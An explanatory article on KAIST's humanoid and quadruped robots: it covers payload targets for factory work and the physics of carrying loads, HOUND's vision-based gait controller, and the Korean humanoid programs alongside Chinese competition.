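| KAIST humanoid | 165 cm, 75 kg as announced | 3.25 m/s, legs only, on a treadmill; no figure from the soccer field | Kick toward a goal, probably at a stationary ball | Videos and news reports; papers only on the one-legged hopper |
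| Noetix humanoid | 180 cm, 60 kg in the sprint | 7.14 m/s average over 100 m, with a tape measure and video | None reported | Paper by Huang and colleagues, with each training change tested in simulation |
| Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid) | Large group | 11.6 m/s average over 100 m, in a race | None reported | Race results in Global Times |
| Lightning (Honor) | About 168 cm in April | 7.0 m/s average over a half-marathon and 11.2 m/s over 100 m, in races | None reported | Race results from the Associated Press and Global Times |
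| T1 (Booster Robotics) | 120 cm, 30 kg | No top speed in the soccer papers | Finds, chases and kicks the ball using its own camera | Counted attempts by Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues; RoboCup matches |
| Atlas (Boston Dynamics) | Not given in the soccer reports | Not given in the soccer reports | Ghost Rabona; no account of how it locates the ball | Company film and news reports, including Lee |

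## From demonstrations toward factory work, April to December 2026

Park wants the humanoid to work in factories. In the April interview with Popular Science, he set a payload target of 25 kg or more because South Korea's factory workforce is aging. Few young people want welding or assembly jobs, and there aren't enough older skilled workers and foreign laborers to fill the gap. A robot that can carry only light objects would be of little use in these factories, and according to the magazine, most humanoids on the market carry far less than 25 kg.

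By October the robot was partway to the target. 정 (2026) previewed a 13 October KAIST event in *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다* ("KAIST's president becomes Iron Man"), writing that Park's team would present a humanoid able to carry 15 kg or more. A week later, 박 (2026) reported in *황정아 의원, 국감장서 KAIST 휴머노이드 소개…문워크 춤도* ("Lawmaker introduces KAIST humanoid at audit") that the robot can lift 20 kg. Neither article describes a test, but both figures can be right, since a robot can usually lift more while standing than it can carry while walking.

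The second article covers a National Assembly audit at KAIST on 20 October. Lawmaker Hwang Jung-a, a KAIST graduate, gave the robot a light push, and it corrected its posture. According to 정, it then moonwalked out of the room to a Michael Jackson song. The push was probably an easy test. If Hwang pushed from the front with 50 newtons for 0.3 seconds, the robot would start to move at about 0.2 m/s. It would then have to shift its support by about 6 cm, by the stepping rule for a weight on a stick, and could do so without stepping if its foot is as long as the hopper's.

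The robot at the audit was 180 cm tall and weighed 72.5 kg, according to 박. A year earlier, KAIST had announced 165 cm and 75 kg. The older figures probably described the planned robot. The new ones may describe a later version than v0.7, but neither report from the audit gives a version number. KAIST had apparently announced nothing newer about the robot by early December.

### Why carrying differs from running

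Running requires high joint torque for a fraction of each step, but carrying a box adds torque for as long as the robot holds it. The box also shifts the center of mass that the robot has to keep balanced.

Suppose a 75 kg robot holds a box whose center is 30 cm in front of its own center of mass. The combined center of mass moves forward by

shift = m · d / (M + m)

where m is the mass of the box, d its distance in front of the robot's center of mass, and M the mass of the robot. A 15 kg box shifts it by 15 × 0.30 / 90 = 0.05 meters, and a 25 kg box by 25 × 0.30 / 100 = 0.075 meters. Using 72.5 kg for the robot changes these results by only 1 or 2 millimeters.

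| | No box | 15 kg | 25 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward shift of the center of mass | 0 | 5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Distance left to the toe of a 20 cm foot | 10 cm | 5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Torque the box adds at the waist | 0 | 44 newton-meters | 74 newton-meters |
| Torque the box adds at each shoulder | 0 | 22 newton-meters | 37 newton-meters |
| Knee torque, one bent leg, knee 15 cm forward | 110 newton-meters | 132 newton-meters | 147 newton-meters |
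| Knee torque, holding the pose for a 30 cm step | 230 newton-meters | 270 newton-meters | 300 newton-meters |

The waist and shoulder figures assume those joints are in line with the robot's center of mass and leave out the weight of the arms. The knee figures assume the robot has leaned back far enough to balance the box.

That lean is only 5 cm with the lighter box and 7.5 cm with the heavier one, but the robot has to time it correctly. If it leans back before the box leaves the shelf, it starts tipping backward. If it leans too late, it has only 2.5 cm of foot left in front of its center of mass. With the center of mass 0.8 m high, the zero-moment point moves about 8 cm for every meter per second squared of acceleration, so with 2.5 cm left the robot could slow down at only about 0.3 m/s² before it had to take a step.

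The controller also has to account for the load. When the team trained the hopper's flip, it varied the simulated robot's mass by up to 15% and its center of mass by up to 3 cm. A 15 kg box adds 20% to a 75 kg robot and shifts its center of mass by 5 cm, so even the lighter load falls outside both ranges. A humanoid trained with similar variations would need more training with boxes of different weights. The robot may be able to estimate the weight from the current in its arm motors if its arms have low-ratio gears like its legs.

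Holding both sides of a box also keeps the arms from swinging, so they can't cancel the twist from the legs.

On paper, the knees are strong enough, but they have little torque to spare on a high step. Holding the pose for a 30 cm step while carrying 25 kg takes about 300 newton-meters, close to the 320 peak that Choe and colleagues calculated for the 2025 knee. Rising from that pose takes more, and gear losses reduce what the knee can deliver. The back leg can help by pushing off, but the robot would probably have to climb more slowly than it does empty-handed, or keep to lower steps.

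Heat may limit the robot more than peak torque does. Heat in the motor's coils rises with the square of the torque, so carrying a 25 kg box in the gentler crouch produces 78% more of it. A sprint lasts seconds, but a delivery across a factory can take minutes, and the next one follows immediately. Factory work therefore depends on the torque a joint can sustain for an hour, which KAIST hasn't published for the humanoid. Walking with nearly straight knees would reduce the heat a great deal, and the team designed the hopper's knee to allow it.

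Popular Science describes the team's quasi-direct drive actuators as built for this kind of work. Their high peak torque suits heavy lifting, but Wensing and colleagues noted that a robot carrying loads at walking pace might do better with higher gear ratios. Park's choice makes more sense for a robot that must also recover from stumbles and work alongside people, because its joints give way when pushed.

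### Who builds the rest of the robot

In September 2025, KAIST planned for the robot to carry heavy objects, turn valves, cranks and door handles, push carts and climb ladders, according to Asia Business Daily. These tasks require arms and hands as well as legs. Park's group shares the work with four others.

| Part | Group |
|---|---|
| Legs, motors and movement | Hae-Won Park, KAIST |
| Arms | Jemin Hwangbo, KAIST |
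| Hands | Sangbae Kim, MIT |
| Finding its position and route | Hyun Myung, KAIST |
| Handling objects by sight | Jaechul Kim and Jaehwan Lim, KAIST |

The weakest of these parts limits the payload. If the robot holds a 25 kg box by pressing on its sides, and the friction coefficient between hands and cardboard is 0.5, each hand has to press with about 245 newtons, a force equal to the box's weight that might buckle a soft carton. Putting the hands under the box avoids this, but then the robot has to get its fingers underneath. The arms' own weight also reduces the payload, because the legs have to carry it too.

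When the robot pushes a cart, the wheels carry the weight, but the handle pushes back, so the robot has to lean forward. If its feet slip while it turns a valve, the robot may rotate instead of the valve. The arms and legs need to share information about forces in such tasks, so the groups can't wait until the end to combine their parts.

The October reports don't mention what kind of hands the robot had or describe it handling an object in front of an audience. At the 13 October event, according to 정's preview, Myung's group was to present its own work on navigating unfamiliar spaces with cameras and laser scanners. The preview treats this as a separate project and doesn't say that the humanoid uses it.

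KAIST wants to develop actuators, perception and movement software that many robots and industries can use, rather than concentrate on perfecting one robot. Park's humanoid could therefore be valuable to KAIST even if no factory buys it, as long as its motors or controllers are used in other machines.

### A four-legged robot that chooses its own gait

Park's laboratory has combined vision and movement most fully in HOUND. In the July 2026 paper in *Science Robotics*, Kang and colleagues described a controller that uses what the robot sees to select either a trot or a bound, a gait in which the two front legs move together and the two hind legs move together.

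The controller builds on the short computed movements that the team used in place of animal recordings. One network learns to compress three successive snapshots of such a movement into 16 numbers. Two more networks, one for each gait, learn to turn those numbers into the joint torques that the optimization program calculated. Changing the 16 numbers changes each gait's speed, rhythm or body height.

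Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to adjust the strides. A hundred times a second, the policy outputs the 16 numbers and a correction for each of the robot's 12 joints. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1 that selects the gait, with a trot below 0.5 and a bound otherwise. The robot keeps each choice of gait for half a second. The torque at a joint is

torque = stride torque + 80 · (default angle + 0.2 · correction − actual angle) − 2 · joint speed

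A correction of 1 adds 16 newton-meters of torque. On flat ground, the stride torque makes up most of the total. When HOUND jumped over a log, which the computed movements didn't include, the corrections made up a larger share.

HOUND sees the terrain with a depth camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distance with a laser. The camera gives a detailed picture but reaches only about 3 meters. At 4 m/s the robot covers 2 meters between gait choices, and the team wanted it to see at least two choices ahead, or 4 meters. The LiDAR covers the ground out to 5 meters in less detail.

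The policy first trained with exact terrain heights from the simulator. A second network then learned to produce the same terrain description from camera and LiDAR data, so the policy could work on the real robot without retraining.

HOUND chose sensible gaits outdoors and on the indoor course. At a commanded speed of 2 m/s, it trotted over a 17.5 cm obstacle and bounded over a 44 cm one. On the same terrain, it trotted at 1 m/s and bounded above 4 m/s. It also leaped over a 60 cm step, reaching 4.25 m/s, and jumped off a 90 cm ledge. The 6 m/s in KAIST's announcement was a momentary peak just before HOUND landed from a jump down three stairs, so it isn't comparable to the 6.5 m/s the robot had sustained on a treadmill.

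In simulation, Kang and colleagues compared this controller with versions that could only trot or only bound, on seven terrains and at various speeds. They scored success, speed and energy use. The controller that could choose its gait did best in 44% of the comparisons, against 32% for bounding and 24% for trotting. It also seldom did badly, which matters more on mixed terrain than winning every time. On average it fell 5% short of the best score, while the bounding controller fell 13% short and the trotting one 25%.

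To test how much the computed strides contributed, the team removed their torque from the finished controller in another simulation, and its success on high steps fell from 94.6% to 2.9%. This shows that the controller relies on the strides, but not that a robot needs them, because a policy trained without them would have learned to produce the torque some other way. The team also trained such policies, each for a single terrain. These policies used about as little energy as the full method, but their success varied a lot between terrains.

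The team also tried adversarial motion priors, using the same computed movements as examples. On flat ground, this method succeeded about as often as the new one but used more energy. When the researchers added their usual rewards for a tidy gait, the version with trotting examples almost never cleared the hurdles. The discriminator gave higher scores to movements that resembled flat-ground trotting, which can't get a robot over a high hurdle. Recordings of people walking on a level floor could likewise make the humanoid worse at stairs if the style reward is too strict.

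### What would have to change for two legs

Kang and colleagues write that the method should work on humanoids if engineers compute suitable movements for them, and their video includes a first attempt with HOUND on its hind legs. A South Korean government program for industrial humanoids paid for part of the work, so it is already connected to Park's humanoid.

Sideways balance is probably the biggest obstacle. Because the computed movements lie in a vertical plane, they include no torque for the joints that move the legs sideways. On HOUND, the corrections could supply all of that torque because a four-legged robot usually has feet on the ground on both sides. A humanoid on one foot starts to fall toward the other side at every step. If 62 kg of its mass is centered 10 cm to the side of the supporting hip, that hip needs about 60 newton-meters just to keep the pelvis level. Either the corrections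 would have to supply this much torque at every step, or the team would have to compute movements in three dimensions, which takes longer.

The program also treats the robot as a single rigid body, which ignores the motion of the legs' mass. Two legs like the hopper's make up about a third of the mass of a 75 kg humanoid, and swinging one forward pushes back on the body. A model for the humanoid would need to include the moving legs, as well as ankles, which HOUND doesn't have.

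HOUND's controller is also weakest at some of the movements a factory robot needs most. A worker carrying a box between machines constantly turns and sidesteps, but the team trained the controller to steer only within about three degrees of straight ahead at speeds above 2 m/s, and the team lists fast turns and sideways walking as future work. Someone still has to tell HOUND how fast and in which direction to go. The controller decides how to cross the terrain, and a navigation system like Myung's would have to choose the destination and route.

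At the slower pace of factory work, the robot would not need to see as far ahead. If it walks at 1.5 m/s and makes a choice every half second, it needs to see only 1.5 meters to look two choices ahead, well within the depth camera's range. But a box held in front of its body can hide that stretch of floor, so the robot would need lower cameras or a memory of the ground it saw before the box covered it.

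### A stage performance and a factory shift

Popular Science objects that a humanoid's success in demonstrations doesn't necessarily mean it can last a shift in a factory. Honda's ASIMO could walk across a trade show stage, but Honda quietly retired it after more than two decades of work. The same objection applies to KAIST's robot, which is best known for appearing on a soccer field and moonwalking out of an audit.

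The article doesn't quote a direct reply from Park, but it next discusses his payload target and the labor shortage behind it. Earlier in the interview, he argues that no control software can make up for inadequate hardware. He has watched junior researchers spend days looking for errors in code when the fault was a loose screw or a broken solder joint.

The payload target answers part of the objection, since a robot that can carry 25 kg could do a useful job, but it doesn't show that the robot could do that job all day. Park's point about hardware is a good reason to build better joints and also to doubt demonstrations, because screws come loose over thousands of steps and a demonstration lasts only minutes. When one of HOUND's legs broke during testing, the controller kept the robot balanced by moving the damaged leg differently, even though it had never trained for that. A factory would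 still have had to stop the robot and repair it.

Factory work requires far higher reliability than a show. A robot that moves one box every 30 seconds moves 960 in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, it would drop or miss nearly ten of them, and it would need a rate of about 99.9% to average less than one failure a shift. A fall is worse than a missed box because the robot and a 25 kg load together weigh about 100 kg. An emergency stop that cuts the power would not make a walking robot safe, because the robot would collapse.

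Another objection is that factory robots don't need to look like people. Song Sung-hyuk, an engineering professor at Sogang University, argues in *사람을 닮는 로봇을 넘어, 사람을 뛰어넘는 로봇으로* ("Beyond robots that resemble people, to robots that surpass them"; 전자신문, 2026) that industrial robots became faster than workers because they don't copy the human body. A robot with human hands and legs that works as people do would be limited to roughly human performance. Song has an interest in the argument, since he is also chief technology officer of a robotics company and has developed an alternative, a gripper modeled on an elephant's trunk. But the argument holds for a fixed station where the same task repeats all day.

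Park partly agrees. He told Popular Science that wheels can be efficient for high-speed movement, and that a shipyard robot doesn't have to resemble a worker. His laboratory's wall-climbing robot MARVEL has four legs, and the magnets in its feet switch on or off in about 5 milliseconds. It can walk up a steel wall at 0.7 m/s and hang from a ceiling.

The case for a humanoid therefore rests on places where one robot has to do many jobs designed for people. A wheeled robot with two arms can carry boxes across a flat floor more easily and with no risk of tripping, but it can't climb a ladder to reach a valve. KAIST's list of tasks supports using a humanoid if a customer needs a combination of them, but much less so if the customer only needs carts pushed. Park also allows that the first big market may lie elsewhere, as it did for drones, which became popular when video creators wanted aerial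 shots.

Other companies are trying humanoids in simpler jobs first. In *Humanoids join CJ's packing line*, Kan (2026) describes a two-armed robot that does light work, putting cushioning paper into shipping boxes at a warehouse in Yongin, south of Seoul. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics are training Atlas for car manufacturing at a plant in the US state of Georgia, according to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026). The Korean company KNR Systems is building a two-tonne humanoid, 2.9 m tall, for very heavy loads. In November its legs walked forward, turned and stepped sideways, as 이데일리 (2026) reported in *케이엔알시스템, 2t급 휴머노이드 하체 보행 성공* ("KNR Systems' two-tonne humanoid legs walk").

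### Korean humanoids and Chinese hardware

Park's robot is one of several Korean humanoids that depend on public money. The Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials leads the group developing Kairos, a 170 cm, 80 kg humanoid that shares its name with KAIST's test factory. The group started in October 2025 with a government budget of 100 billion won, and in April 2026 it showed the robot walking on stage and shaking hands. Asia Business Daily reports that the group plans to supply an improved version to more than 20 research institutions by mid-2027 and to operate more than 100 robots in a hall for collecting training data. The group wants Kairos to inspect cars on an assembly line and do housework.

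K-PEX comes from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), which works with the LG group and has about 50 billion won in public and private funding. Its researchers want an AI model that combines sight, touch, language and movement, so that the robot can work out what to do when someone asks it to tidy a house. In May 2026 KIST had not yet released footage of K-PEX moving. KIST's president, Oh Sangrok, said Korea now needed robots that do physical work instead of tricks.

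KAIST takes part in both projects, though the article doesn't say which of its groups are involved. Park's robot clearly moved better than anything either project had shown by May. Kairos and K-PEX focus more on understanding instructions and collecting data on everyday tasks, the areas where Park's robot has shown the least.

AI Sapiens, from the Korean company Robotis, has a different purpose. In August 2026, 설 (2026) reported in *"사람처럼 뛰고 돈다"…대학 연구팀이 만든 'K-휴머노이드' 현장* ("It runs and spins like a person") that Robotis had given four university teams the robot and its basic software for free. After about a month of training in simulation and on the robot, the teams showed a taekwondo kick, a handstand, a running jump and a crawl under a bar 60 to 70 cm high. Starting with a finished robot clearly saved them time, but their demonstrations are little evidence of how it would handle heavy work.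 At a trade fair in November, three AI Sapiens danced to K-pop, while a humanoid from another Korean company, A-Robot, lifted an 8 kg dumbbell (설, 2026, *'K팝 칼군무 추고 8kg 덤벨까지'⋯2026 로보월드 달군 K-로봇*, "From K-pop dances to 8 kg dumbbells").

Robotis wants AI Sapiens to replace the Chinese robots that many Korean researchers use. At the August event, Park Il-woo said that many university laboratories have a Unitree G1 and often no Korean parts, as 설 reports. He manages robotics programs at the government agency that also supports Hae-Won Park's industrial humanoid work. A laboratory that depends on an imported robot is exposed to changes in its price, its software or trade rules. Korean manufacturers also miss out on the researchers who would find faults in their robots and write software for them.

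The dependence may spread from laboratories to factories. *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI* (Chen, 2026) describes how Unitree, Ubtech, Agibot and other Chinese companies are looking for factory trials and commercial projects in South Korea. They still face hurdles such as certification and finding local partners. The South Korean government has proposed 3.1 trillion won for physical AI in 2027 and wants to support 500 AI factories by 2030, which makes the market attractive to both foreign and Korean suppliers. There is a case for letting the Chinese companies in, since manufacturers that are short of workers now would otherwise have to wait years for a Korean robot.

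Park's team avoids much of this dependence by making its own actuators. That protects its own research, but other laboratories will keep buying the G1 unless they can get a Korean robot. Robotis published the core software of AI Sapiens in August, and Kairos already has a distribution plan. KAIST doesn't seem to have announced a distribution plan for Park's humanoid.
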